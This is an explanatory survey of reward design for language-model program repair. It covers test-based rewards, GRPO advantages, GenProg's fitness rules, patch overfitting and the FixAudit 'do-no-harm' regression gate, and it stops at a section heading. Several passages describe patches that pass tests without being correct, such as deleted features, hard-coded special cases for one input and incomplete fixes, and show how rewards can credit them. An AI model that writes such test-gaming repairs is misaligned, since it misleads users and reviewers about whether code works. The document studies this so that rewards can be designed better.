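# Do-no-harm rewards in program repair by language models: penalising broken tests and the effect on how much models edit

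## Program repair, test suites and reward functions

Automated program repair is the use of software tools to fix bugs without a programmer writing the fix. A repair tool takes a faulty program and produces a patch, which is a set of changes to the source code. The tool also needs a description of what the program should do. This is usually a test suite, a collection of small checks that each run the program on a chosen input and compare the result with an expected one. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018) describe the standard setting in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*. Some tests pass on the faulty program and represent behaviour that already works, at least one test fails and represents the bug, and the tool looks for a patch that makes all the tests pass.

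*On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness* (2026) divides program repair into three phases: fault localisation (finding the suspicious code), patch generation, and patch validation (running the tests on each candidate). Earlier tools generated candidates by searching through possible changes or by solving constraints derived from the tests. A language model can instead read the faulty program and write a corrected one. Researchers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which test results determine which repairs the model becomes more likely to produce. Some reward rules are meant to protect what already works. In *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) give zero reward to any repair that breaks a passing test, a principle they call "do no harm".

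### A buggy function and five tests

The Python function below should return `True` for leap years. In the Gregorian calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400. The function leaves out the rule about 400.

```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Suppose the suite has five tests, which expect `False` for 1900, 2023 and 2100, and `True` for 2000 and 2024. The function gives the right answer for all of these years except 2000. The test for 2000 is therefore the target test, the failing test that a repair should make pass, and the other four are the previously passing tests. Replacing `return False` with `return year % 400 == 0` repairs the function for every year.

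A repair can also break code that worked. A programmer who saw that the century rule gives the wrong answer for 2000 might delete it, leaving only the last line. The function would then give the right answer for 2000 but treat 1900 and 2100 as leap years, and two tests that used to pass would fail. Each of these failures is a regression, a term that also covers damage to working behaviour that no test checks.

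Benchmarks built from real software make the same division under other names. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories. Each task pairs a reported issue with the change that developers made to resolve it. They call the target tests "fail-to-pass" and the previously passing tests "pass-to-pass". The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A model solves a task only if every test of both kinds passes.

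Their pass-to-pass list also excludes any test that fails after the developers' own fix, so a model is not penalised for failing a test of behaviour the developers meant to change. This precaution matters for any rule that protects existing behaviour, because a passing test can expect the buggy behaviour. Yu and colleagues describe tools that generate tests by running the program and recording what it returns. Applied to the leap-year function, such a tool could produce a test expecting `False` for 2400, which the buggy function would pass and the correct repair would fail.

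Passing every test is also weaker than being right. A patch that passes all available tests is a plausible patch, and *ComPass* (2026) reserves the word "correct" for a plausible patch that is equivalent in behaviour to the fix the developer intended. The rest overfit to the tests. Yu and colleagues distinguish two ways for this to happen, and a one-line change to the leap-year function can produce either:

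- Incomplete fixing. With `return year == 2000` in place of `return False`, all five tests pass, but the function still gives the wrong answer for 1600 and 2400. The patch repairs only part of the set of inputs on which the program was wrong.
- Regression introduction. With `return year % 200 == 0`, all five tests pass and every year divisible by 400 comes out right. But 1800 was not a leap year, the original function knew as much, and the patched one returns `True`. The patch breaks inputs on which the program was right.

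A single patch can do both. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues objected that earlier evaluations had used the same tests to repair programs and to judge the patches, which cannot separate correct patches from overfitting ones. A sixth test on 1800, kept back until the repair was finished, would expose the `% 200` patch, but a reward computed from the original five tests would give it the same score as the correct fix.

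### Test results as reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces an answer, a procedure gives it a numerical score (the reward), and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The model does not need a reference answer to copy. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers on this kind of training and sorted the rewards by source: checks that a tool can run, such as compilers and tests; similarity to a reference answer; and scores from a learned judge. For repair, they recommend running the tests wherever possible, since a patch can closely resemble the reference and still be wrong. They see the sparseness of pass-or-fail feedback as the main difficulty, because a model may attempt a hard bug many times without receiving any reward.

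A reward function can turn the five test results into one number in several ways. An all-tests reward is 1 if the repaired program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A partial-credit reward is the share of tests passed, so the unmodified leap-year function earns 0.8 and the version without its century rule earns 0.6. A do-no-harm gate gives zero to any repair that causes a regression, whatever else it fixes. The designer decides what else a repair must do to earn a reward. If it must pass the target test, the gate and the all-tests reward give the same result for every repair of the leap-year function, because only one test was failing. They can differ when a program has several failing tests, because a repair can fix the target and break nothing but leave other tests failing.

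Many of the systems that train on such rewards use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. Older methods trained a second model to estimate how much reward to expect on each problem. GRPO does without it: the language model answers the same prompt several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation. For a group of *G* answers with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of answer *i* is

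$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token in the answer (a word, symbol or part of one) receives the same advantage. So if a model fixes a bug with one necessary line and adds forty unnecessary ones, training on the test result alone reinforces all forty-one lines.

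A group of four answers to the leap-year bug might contain the correct one-line fix, a complete rewrite that passes all the tests, a deletion of the century rule that breaks two tests, and the unmodified program. Under the do-no-harm gate, their rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The rewrite gets the same advantage as the one-line fix, and the deletion gets the same advantage as the unmodified program. Partial credit gives rewards of 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.8, which changes the last two advantages to about −1.5 and −0.3. It penalises damage more than inaction, but it also rewards the one-line fix and the rewrite equally.

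When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the test results do not change the model. This happens on bugs the model always fixes and on bugs it never fixes. If eight repairs all pass, the model learns nothing from whether they changed one line or thirty, and if all eight earn zero under the gate, it learns nothing from which ones did damage. Nearly unanimous groups have the opposite effect because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, dividing by a small standard deviation makes the advantages large. In a group with one regression and seven clean fixes, the regression gets an advantage of about −2.6 and each fix gets about +0.4. A gate on regressions therefore penalises damage most strongly on bugs where the model rarely causes it.

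GRPO also limits how far a single update can shift a token's probability, by the same proportion in either direction, and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model. *DAPO* (2025), the variant that Tang and colleagues use, raises the upward limit so that rare successful answers can gain probability faster, and replaces prompts whose answers were all correct or all incorrect with prompts that produced a mixture. It also removes the drift penalty, weights answers in proportion to their length, and penalises answers that exceed a length limit.

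### Three senses of edit conservatism

"Edit conservatism" can mean any of three things that people may want from a careful repair. The first is that the program still does whatever it did correctly before. The second is that little of the text changes, so that a reviewer has few lines to read and the original author still recognises the code. The third is that the model decides not to edit code when it is unsure.

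It is easy to keep behaviour while changing nearly all the text. This version of the leap-year function retains only the first line of the original:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    divisors = [d for d in (4, 100, 400) if year % d == 0]
    return len(divisors) % 2 == 1
```

An ordinary year has none of the three divisors, an ordinary leap year has one, a century year such as 1900 has two, and a year such as 2000 has all three, so an odd count means a leap year. The function is right for every year, passes all five tests and causes no regression, but a reviewer would have to work out why it is right. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) give an example from an actual model in *When Models Edit Too Much*. A Python function had a boundary error that could be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input validation and handling of missing values. Both versions passed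 the same five tests. Zhu and colleagues call this over-editing, which means a working repair that changes more code than the fix requires.

A small edit can also break working code. The patch with `% 200` changes a single line and breaks the 1800 case. Edit size is also separate from whether a model leaves code alone when unsure. A model that makes a one-line edit to every program, including correct ones, changes little text but never leaves a program alone. Another model might return most programs untouched and rewrite the few it does edit. Returning every program unchanged is perfectly conservative in all three senses but fixes no bugs, so a measure of conservatism means little without the share of bugs fixed.

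Of the three, the amount of changed text is the simplest to measure. The measure is usually based on Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. The sequences can be made up of lines or of tokens, which are keywords, names, numbers, operators and punctuation marks. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, divide the number of line edits by the number of lines in the buggy program and call the result the edit cost. Zhu and colleagues strip out comments and formatting, count the token edits between the two function bodies, and divide by the token count of the longer one.

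The table below compares six possible answers for the leap-year function. The reward column assumes a do-no-harm gate that also requires the target test to pass.

| Answer | Tests passed | Reward | Line-level edit cost | Token-level distance | Behaviour over all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Wrong for 2000 and 2400 |
| Delete the century rule | 3 of 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Wrong for 1800, 1900 and 2100 |
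| `return year == 2000` | 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.18 | Wrong for 2400 |
| `return year % 200 == 0` | 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.26 | Wrong for 1800 |
| `return year % 400 == 0` | 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.26 | Correct |
| Rewrite that counts divisors | 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.73 | Correct |

The three one-line patches score the same when edits are measured by line. Token-level distance gives the `% 200` patch and the correct fix the same score, and it gives the overfitted `year == 2000` patch a lower one, so a small edit is not necessarily correct. A large distance is not necessarily a fault either, since some bugs need large repairs. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract the distance of the known smallest fix from that of the model's repair. For the rewrite, this excess is 0.73 − 0.26 = 0.47.

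The reward column does not depend on the distance columns. A do-no-harm gate could still lead to smaller edits, because each changed line might break something and lose the model its reward. But a model could also learn to write thorough rewrites that pass the tests, and Ke and colleagues found that edits grew during training when the reward measured only correctness. Or it could learn to avoid risky edits and leave difficult bugs unfixed. Which of the three senses of conservatism does a penalty on regressions produce, and how many fixes are lost as a result?

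## Search-based repair before language models and its overfitting to tests

Researchers had to decide how much to penalise a repair for breaking a test well before they trained language models on test results. GenProg, the best-known early tool, repairs C programs using a search modelled on biological evolution. It keeps a population of altered copies of the faulty program, scores each copy on the tests, and builds the next generation from copies with high scores. In *GenProg* (2012), Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues describe a scoring rule that tolerates copies that break previously passing tests, and an acceptance rule that rejects such copies as final repairs.

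### How GenProg scores and accepts a patch

GenProg first runs the tests and records which statements each one executes. It never changes a statement that the target test does not execute. Statements that only the target test executes get a weight of 1, and those that a previously passing test also executes get 0.01 or, in a second attempt, 0. GenProg is more likely to change statements with high weights, so most changes fall on code that the passing tests do not use.

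A mutation deletes the chosen statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps it with another, with equal probability. GenProg can take the other statement from anywhere in the same program but never writes new code, on the theory that a programmer who forgot a check in one place probably wrote it correctly somewhere else. A crossover step then exchanges the later parts of two variants. In the experiments, each population had 40 variants and each search ran for at most ten generations.

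The score of a variant *P*, called its fitness, is a weighted count of the tests it passes:

$$\text{fitness}(P) = W_{\text{pos}} \times (\text{previously passing tests that } P \text{ passes}) + W_{\text{neg}} \times (\text{target tests that } P \text{ passes})$$

Le Goues and colleagues set the first weight to 1 and the second to 10 so that the score would emphasise fixing the fault. They chose these values by judgement and found that they worked well. A variant that does not compile scores zero, and GenProg discards it.

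The leap-year function shows which variants these weights favour. With an added test that expects `False` for 1800, the original function passes five tests and fails one, the target test for the year 2000. A variant that always returns the opposite of the original's answer therefore passes the target test and fails the other five.

| Variant | Previously passing tests passed | Target test | Fitness | Tests failed | Accepted |
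|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified function | 5 of 5 | Fails | 5 | 1 | No |
| Opposite answer for every year | 0 of 5 | Passes | 10 | 5 | No |
| Century rule deleted | 2 of 5 | Passes | 12 | 3 | No |
| `return year % 200 == 0` | 4 of 5 | Passes | 14 | 1 | No |
| `return year % 400 == 0` | 5 of 5 | Passes | 15 | 0 | Yes |

The inverted function scores twice as much as the original. If GenProg uses the one of its two selection methods that picks parents in proportion to fitness, the inverted function is twice as likely to contribute to the next generation. This advantage depends on the size of the test suite. Fixing the target counts as much as ten passing tests, so when the original passes only five, any variant that fixes the target scores higher. With 51 previously passing tests, the median in SWE-bench, a variant that fixed one target and broke all the other tests would score 10, while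 the original would score 51.

Damage during a search need not be permanent, since a later mutation or crossover can restore what an earlier one broke. The search succeeds only when a variant passes every test, so GenProg would never deliver the inverted function as a patch. In reward terms, the fitness function gives partial credit with extra weight on the target, and the acceptance rule is an all-tests reward.

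Le Goues and colleagues use the example of a web server that crashes on a malicious request to explain why the previously passing tests are necessary. A variant of the server that ignores every request no longer crashes, so it passes a test that checks only for the crash. It would fail a second test that fetches an ordinary page.

Other versions of the score penalise damage more. *Astor* (2018), a framework for Java repair tools that includes a version of GenProg, counts failing tests. This makes the inverted function the worst in the table, but the unmodified function ties with the `% 200` patch, which is much closer to a repair. Such scores guide the search poorly, and *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) suggests this is because a test only passes or fails, so the total contains little information about which of two broken candidates is nearer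 to working.

Requiring every test to pass does not keep GenProg's edits small, because its search does not penalise unnecessary changes that break no test. The first variant to pass every test usually contains at least ten times as many changes as the repair needs, so GenProg ends with a minimisation step. This step lists the differences between the variant and the original program and discards those that the tests do not require, until removing any one of the remaining changes would make a test fail. The final patches averaged 5.1 lines.

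Le Goues and colleagues tried GenProg on 16 programs, each with one failing test and usually two to six passing ones. It repaired every program at least once and succeeded in 77% of trials. Seven of the 16 final patches only deleted code. The researchers inspected the patches by hand and judged them acceptable, but some removed a feature along with the bug. One fault in PHP let an attacker overflow a size calculation by replacing a single character many times in a long string. The patch turned off single-character replacement, so the function returned the string unchanged. None of the three passing tests depended on that feature. The researchers considered this a legitimate response to a security hole but warned that disabling features could do harm elsewhere.

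### Patches checked against independent tests

Smith and colleagues measured how well such patches do on tests not used in the repair. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that students had submitted in an introductory course at the University of California, Davis. Each assignment had two independent test suites, one of which the instructor wrote from the specification. The researchers produced the other mostly by running KLEE, a tool that analyses a program and generates inputs to exercise its branches, on a reference solution. In the main experiment, they used the instructor's suite to repair programs and the other suite to judge the patches. Researchers applied the same kind of check to language models in 2025.

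They ran GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, a simpler tool that tries single edits at random, on the 778 program versions that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. Each tool made 62,240 attempts, 20 on every version with each of four sizes of test suite. GenProg patched 59.9% of the versions and TrpAutoRepair 57.1%. Each patch necessarily passed all the tests in the suite used to guide the repair. The median patch from each tool passed 75% of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair.

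Larger repair suites led to better patches. The more tests a program had passed before repair, the more likely TrpAutoRepair was to break untested behaviour, and its "repaired" program was often worse than the faulty one. GenProg's patches to nearly correct programs barely improved those programs' results on the held-out tests. Working software with a reported bug is usually nearly correct too, so a patch can break much more than it can fix.

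One of the assignments asked for the median of three numbers. A student's version passed six of the instructor's seven tests and five of KLEE's six. Smith and colleagues gave it to GenProg with KLEE's tests as the repair suite. One resulting patch made the function return the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. Only one of KLEE's tests has a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number is the median, so the patch passed all six. On the instructor's tests, it fixed (8, 2, 6) but broke two cases the student had right, (6, 2, 8) and (8, 6, 2). A do-no-harm gate computed from KLEE's tests would have given this patch full reward.

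That example reflects a general result. When Smith and colleagues swapped which suite was used to build patches and which to evaluate them, patches built with the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built with the instructor's tests did on the generated ones. How much it helps to protect passing tests therefore depends on which tests they are, as well as how many.

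The programs in this study are tiny, with reference solutions of 13 to 24 lines and suites of six to ten tests, and larger programs may behave differently. The students' own fixes also overfitted, and Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them and the tools' patches. Overfitting can therefore occur outside random search, even when a person who has read the specification revises code to improve its score.

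### Passing tests by deleting functionality

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reviewed published patches for larger programs from three tools: GenProg, RSRepair (TrpAutoRepair under another name) and AE, which replaces the random search with a deterministic one. GenProg had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects in widely used C programs in an earlier evaluation.

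| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible patches equivalent to a single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

GenProg's five correct patches covered only two of the 105 defects. Most of its other patches failed the tests that were supposed to have validated them. An acceptance rule that forbids regressions has no effect if the test scripts miss them, as these scripts could. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without an error code, not that the image was correct. For PHP, the patched interpreter ran the script that judged the patch. A patch could crash the script and still count as a success, because the harness ignored the part of the exit code that recorded the crash.

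Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 only deleted a statement or block, or inserted a `return` or `exit` that skips some code. Qi and colleagues found a common pattern in which one test exposes a bug in a feature that no other test uses, so deleting the feature makes that test pass without failing any of the others. Some patches removed faulty security checks instead of correcting them, and one of these reopened a known hole in libtiff that let a remote attacker run code. Others broke ordinary functions, including one that left gzip, a file compression program, unable to decompress non-empty files.

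Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to test how well deletion alone would perform. It deletes statements, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or inserts an early `return`. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for three, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for two. Deletion is sometimes the right repair, but these test suites rarely distinguished correct deletions from incorrect ones.

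Qi and colleagues disagreed with the earlier, favourable assessment of GenProg's patches. They also reviewed 11 defects from GenProg's first two papers and judged the patches for nine incorrect. Part of the disagreement is about what a repair is for. Disabling a vulnerable feature may be a sensible emergency measure, but it is a regression for anyone who uses the feature.

Qi and colleagues found that stronger tests eliminated GenProg's incorrect patches but did not lead it to correct ones. They corrected the faulty scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again on the same defects. It produced 13 new patches, all incorrect. After they added tests to rule those out too, it produced none.

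They offer two explanations. First, the tool may be unable to build the correct patch. SPR, a later tool with a richer set of edits, could in principle express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could express only three of those. The leap-year function has the same problem on a small scale because it contains no 400 for GenProg to copy. Second, the search may be too weak. Most of the defects had a single failing test, so if fitness is a plain count of passed tests, the unpatched program scores only one point below a complete repair, and there are no intermediate scores to guide the search.

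A language model can write new code, so it does not share the limits of GenProg's edits. The lack of a gradual signal toward a correct repair remains a problem, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of repairs that all earn zero reward. The incentive to delete code also remains, since a test-based method gives the same reward for removing an untested feature as for repairing it.

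### Incomplete fixes, regressions and generated tests

Yu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of overfitting, incomplete fixes and regressions, which need different remedies. They measured both in patches from Nopol, a Java tool that repairs `if` conditions. Nopol turns the tests into logical constraints and solves for a condition that satisfies them, rather than mutating code at random.

Nopol found patches for 42 of 224 bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real faults from Java projects. Yu and colleagues checked the patches with automatically generated tests, taking the expected results from the developers' fixed versions. They found 13 patches with incomplete fixes and 19 with regressions, including six with both. They read the other 16 patches and judged only two correct, so the generated tests had missed 14 of the 40 incorrect patches. The tests were probably worse at finding incomplete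 fixes than regressions, because they included an input that triggered the bug for only 17 of the 42 bugs. Le, Thung and colleagues also found overfitting in other tools that synthesise patches from the meaning of the program, using two benchmarks that included the student programs.

Yu and colleagues then asked whether generated tests could improve the patches themselves. They used EvoSuite, which bases the expected results in its tests on the unrepaired program's outputs, so some of the tests expect the buggy behaviour. Their method, UnsatGuided, adds the generated tests one at a time and reruns Nopol after each. It keeps a test if Nopol can still find a patch and otherwise discards it, assuming that the test conflicts with the hand-written tests because it recorded the bug.

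Suppose a similar tool has used the original five tests to repair the leap-year function with `year % 200 == 0`. A generated test for 1800 correctly records `False`. The patch fails this test, so the tool has to look for a better condition. If the first patch were instead `year == 2000`, a generated test for 2400 might wrongly record `False`. The patch would pass it, so the tool would keep the test, even though the correct rule would fail it.

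UnsatGuided reduced regressions in 16 of the 19 patches that had them, and in six it eliminated every regression that the generated tests could detect. It made regressions worse for two bugs. It affected incomplete fixes in only four cases, improving two and worsening two. One incorrect patch became correct, and all the correct patches stayed correct.

Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the oracle problem, the difficulty of knowing the right answer for a new input. The old program's output provides that answer only where the program was already correct, and elsewhere the answer must come from another source. A designer could therefore extend a do-no-harm gate with little effort by recording the program's existing behaviour as tests, but some of those tests would expect the buggy output and fail a correct repair.

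### Forbidding edits and preferring small ones

Another approach leaves the tests alone and restricts the edit. Tan, Yoshida and colleagues, in *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair* (2016), read through plausible patches from GenProg and SPR, looking for features that bad patches shared and correct ones almost never had. From these they derived seven forbidden kinds of edit, which they call anti-patterns. Five restrict deletion. A tool may not delete:

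- a `return`, an exit, an assertion or a call that reports an error;
- a conditional or a loop;
- the only statement in a block;
- an assignment to a variable that a following `if` statement tests;
- the update that lets a loop finish.

The other two forbid inserting an early `return` or jump and adding a condition that is always true or always false.

Tan and colleagues added these rules to both tools and tried them on 86 bugs. The modified GenProg removed less functionality than the original in 19 cases, and the modified SPR did so in ten. The rules also shrank the set of candidate patches by an average of 40% for GenProg and 28% for SPR, which made the searches faster. On one of the two benchmarks, the number of patches SPR produced fell from 87 to 54, and all 33 that disappeared were incorrect. *Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools* reports a similar reduction for a Java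 version of GenProg, from 67 plausible patches to 29 across 14 bugs.

The gain in correct repairs was negligible. GenProg went from three correct patches to two and SPR from 12 to 13, while plausible but incorrect patches fell only from 73 to 70 for GenProg and from 59 to 57 for SPR. GenProg lost its repair of a PHP defect whose correct fix deletes an `if` statement, one of the two defects that Qi and colleagues had credited it with fixing. Tan and colleagues claim only that the remaining patches are better hints about where the fault lies, not that they are correct. With the rules, GenProg's patches changed the same line as the developer's fix in 14 more cases.

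Tan and colleagues also tested a simpler rule, banning deletion outright. GenProg without its delete operation still removed behaviour in other ways, such as by inserting an early `return` that skipped many lines, so a rule against one form of damage can divert the search to another with the same effect. On the benchmark where they compared this version with one that used anti-patterns, the anti-pattern version removed less functionality in five cases and changed the right line more often.

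Yuan and Banzhaf (2017), in *ARJA*, made patch size part of the search instead of leaving it to a final clean-up. ARJA repairs Java programs with a genetic search that has two objectives, passing tests and keeping the patch small. It compares candidates by dominance, which avoids having to set how many edits a passing test is worth. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A one-edit patch that passes every test dominates a ten-edit patch that does the same, so the search gives it priority. A one-edit patch that fails two tests and a three-edit patch that fails one do not dominate each other, so the search can keep both.

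The unmodified program is a problem for any search of this kind because it has zero edits, so no patch can dominate it. Requiring a finished repair to pass every test excludes it. Reinforcement learning with a single numerical reward cannot keep edits and tests as separate objectives, so a designer who adds an edit penalty has to choose how much weight to give edits relative to tests.

On 224 Defects4J bugs, ARJA found plausible patches for 59 and correct ones for at least 18, while the Java version of GenProg found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for five. The share of plausibly patched bugs that had a correct patch was therefore 31% for ARJA and 19% for GenProg. But Yuan and Banzhaf also changed how the search represents a patch, which code it may insert and which edits it skips, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preferring small patches.

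More direct evidence suggests that keeping patches small does little to make them correct. Smith and colleagues compared GenProg's patches before and after minimisation and found no significant difference in how many held-out tests they passed. TrpAutoRepair makes only single edits, and its median patch still failed a quarter of the held-out tests. Minimisation does help reviewers, one of the reasons Le Goues and colleagues gave for it.

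Deletion is the standard example of a small patch that is wrong. If the leap-year suite tested only 2000, 2023 and 2024, removing the century rule would pass every test. That deletion and the correct fix each make one edit to one statement, so an objective that counts edits would score them equally. Earlier papers had asked why GenProg could repair defects with simple patches when programmers had used complex ones. Qi and colleagues answered that, for the defects they studied, the simple patches were wrong and programmers had written complex ones because the defects required them.

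## FixAudit: zero reward for any repair that breaks a passing test

GenProg allowed broken tests during its search but not in the final patch. Tang and colleagues apply the ban on broken tests to every repair a model attempts during training. Their system, FixAudit, trains a language model to solve competitive programming problems by correcting a first attempt.

A competitive programming problem has a written specification, a few public example tests, and a larger set of hidden tests that determine whether a program counts as correct. Tang and colleagues designed FixAudit as an alternative to CURE, an earlier system that trains one model to write both programs and tests. CURE writes a batch of programs from scratch, writes tests from the specification alone, and submits the program that passes the most tests. If every program in the batch has a bug, CURE cannot fix any of them. FixAudit starts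 from one program and improves it, using a single model in two roles. The Fixer takes a program and a failing test and returns a corrected program, and the Auditor reads the corrected program and writes a new test intended to break it.

Training has four stages:

- In stage A, the model learns from worked examples to predict what a program will output and to derive the correct output from a specification.
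- Stage B uses reinforcement learning to train the Fixer on first attempts that fail a public test.
- Stage C trains the Auditor to find the bugs that remain in the Fixer's repairs.
- Stage D trains the Fixer again, starting from its own earlier repairs and the Auditor's tests.

Both Fixer stages use a do-no-harm gate, but they reward different things once a repair has passed it.

### The regression set and the round-1 reward

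In stage B, the base model writes a first attempt *P*. The Fixer receives the specification, *P*, and one public test that *P* fails, which is the target test. It returns a repair *P′*. To score the repair, Tang and colleagues collect every test, public or hidden, that *P* already passes. They call this the regression set and never show it to the model. The round-1 reward is

$$R^{(1)} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P' \text{ passes the target test and every test in the regression set} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

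Since the Fixer cannot see the regression set, it has to work out from the specification and the code which behaviour is already right.

FixAudit takes the expected test outputs from a reference solution. This avoids a problem Yu and colleagues had, where some generated tests recorded the buggy program's output as correct. A test enters FixAudit's regression set only if the first attempt's output matches the reference solution's, so the rule doesn't penalise fixing a bug unless the reference solution has the same bug. Contest problems usually have a reference solution, but ordinary software rarely does.

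Tang and colleagues illustrate their approach with a problem about street lanterns. Given the length of a street and the positions of its lanterns, a program must find the smallest radius of light that leaves no part of the street dark. Their flawed attempt, rewritten here with clearer names, is nearly right:

```python
def smallest_radius(length, lanterns):
    lanterns.sort()
    radius = length - lanterns[-1]
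    for left, right in zip(lanterns, lanterns[1:]):
        radius = max(radius, (right - left) / 2)
    return radius
```

It checks the distance from the last lantern to the end of the street and half of each gap between lanterns, but not the distance from the start of the street to the first lantern. On a street of length 10 with lanterns at 8 and 9, it returns 1 when the answer is 8.

Suppose that this is the target test and that the problem has four other tests, all on streets of length 10. The program gives the right answer for lanterns at 2 and 7, at 0 and 10, and at 1, 3 and 9, so those three tests form the regression set. It also fails a hidden test with lanterns at 6 and 10, where it returns 2 instead of 6. The Fixer could respond in several ways:

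- A targeted fix changes the third line to `radius = max(lanterns[0], length - lanterns[-1])`.
- A full rewrite replaces the whole function body with a different and correct calculation.
- A harmful fix changes the third line to `radius = lanterns[0]`, which adds the missing check but loses the one for the end of the street. With lanterns at 2 and 7, it returns 2.5 instead of 3.
- A no-change answer returns the program as it was.
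- A special case adds `if lanterns == [8, 9]: return 8` at the top and leaves the rest alone.

| Answer | Target test | Other failing test | Regression set | Round-1 reward | All-tests reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted fix | Passes | Passes | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full rewrite | Passes | Passes | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful fix | Passes | Passes | 2 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
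| No change | Fails | Fails | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Special case | Passes | Fails | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

As with the leap-year function, edit size does not affect the reward. The harmful fix gets the same reward as no change, although it passes one more test overall.

The special case changes the output for a single input, so it can hardly break anything, and it passes the only failing test that counts. The round-1 reward combines a gate with one visible target test, so it gives full reward to this narrowest possible patch, an extreme form of what Yu and colleagues call incomplete fixing. An all-tests reward would give the patch nothing if another test exposed the same bug. Tang and colleagues train the Auditor because they recognise that round-1 repairs may keep bugs that the tests miss. They do not report whether the Fixer wrote such special cases.

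The same leniency helps when a program has several bugs, because the Fixer can earn the full reward for correcting one of them. The base model solves only about one problem in eight on the first attempt, so a reward that required complete correctness might be too rare to learn from.

*ExecCritic* (2026) trains a coding agent to revise its patches using the results of one selected test. A patch that passes this test but not the full suite earns 0.2. Passing the full suite earns 1.0 after a revision, or 1.5 on the first try. A patch that fixes the selected test therefore earns 0.2 whether it breaks another test or breaks nothing but leaves a second bug in place. FixAudit's round-1 reward gives 0 to the patch that breaks a test and 1 to the harmless one.

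### What the gate changes during training

Training compares each repair with the others in its group, so the gate's effect depends on what else the model produces. For example, a group of eight repairs to one program might include three that pass the target test and break nothing, two that pass it but cause a regression, and three that fail it. A reward based only on the target test would be 1 for five repairs and 0 for three, with a mean of 0.625. With the gate, only three repairs receive a reward of 1, and the mean falls to 0.375. The standard deviation is 0.484 in both cases.

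| Repairs in the group | Reward without gate | Advantage without gate | Reward with gate | Advantage with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 clean fixes | 1 | +0.77 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 2 fixes with a regression | 1 | +0.77 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 3 failures | 0 | −1.29 | 0 | −0.77 |

The gate makes training discourage harmful fixes, whereas training without it would reinforce them as much as clean ones. Because fewer repairs in the group now count as successes, clean fixes also gain a larger advantage and outright failures get a milder penalty.

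The gate has its clearest effect when the model can already fix the target. If all eight repairs pass the target test but two break a passing test, a reward based only on the target would be the same for all eight, so DAPO would replace the prompt. With the gate, the six clean repairs get an advantage of +0.58 and the two harmful ones get −1.73.

On harder bugs, the gate can only stop training from reinforcing harmful repairs. If two of eight repairs fix the target but break a passing test, and the other six fail to fix it, a target-only reward would give each of the two an advantage of +1.73. Under the gate, all eight earn zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages the harmful repairs.

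The round-1 reward also cannot train the model to leave code alone when unsure. The program always fails the target test, so returning it unchanged always earns 0, while a risky edit earns 0 at worst and might earn 1. Doing nothing could be better only if breaking a passing test earned less than leaving the program unchanged, as in systems that give broken tests a negative reward.

The gate also protects only the tests that the first attempt passed. On three of the benchmarks, the base model's programs pass an average of 28% of the hidden tests, and on the hardest, CodeContests, 19%. When a first attempt passes no tests, the regression set is empty and the Fixer can discard the whole program without risking its reward under the gate. A gate would protect far more in working software such as the SWE-bench repositories, where most tests usually pass before the repair.

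### The Auditor and its unreliable tests

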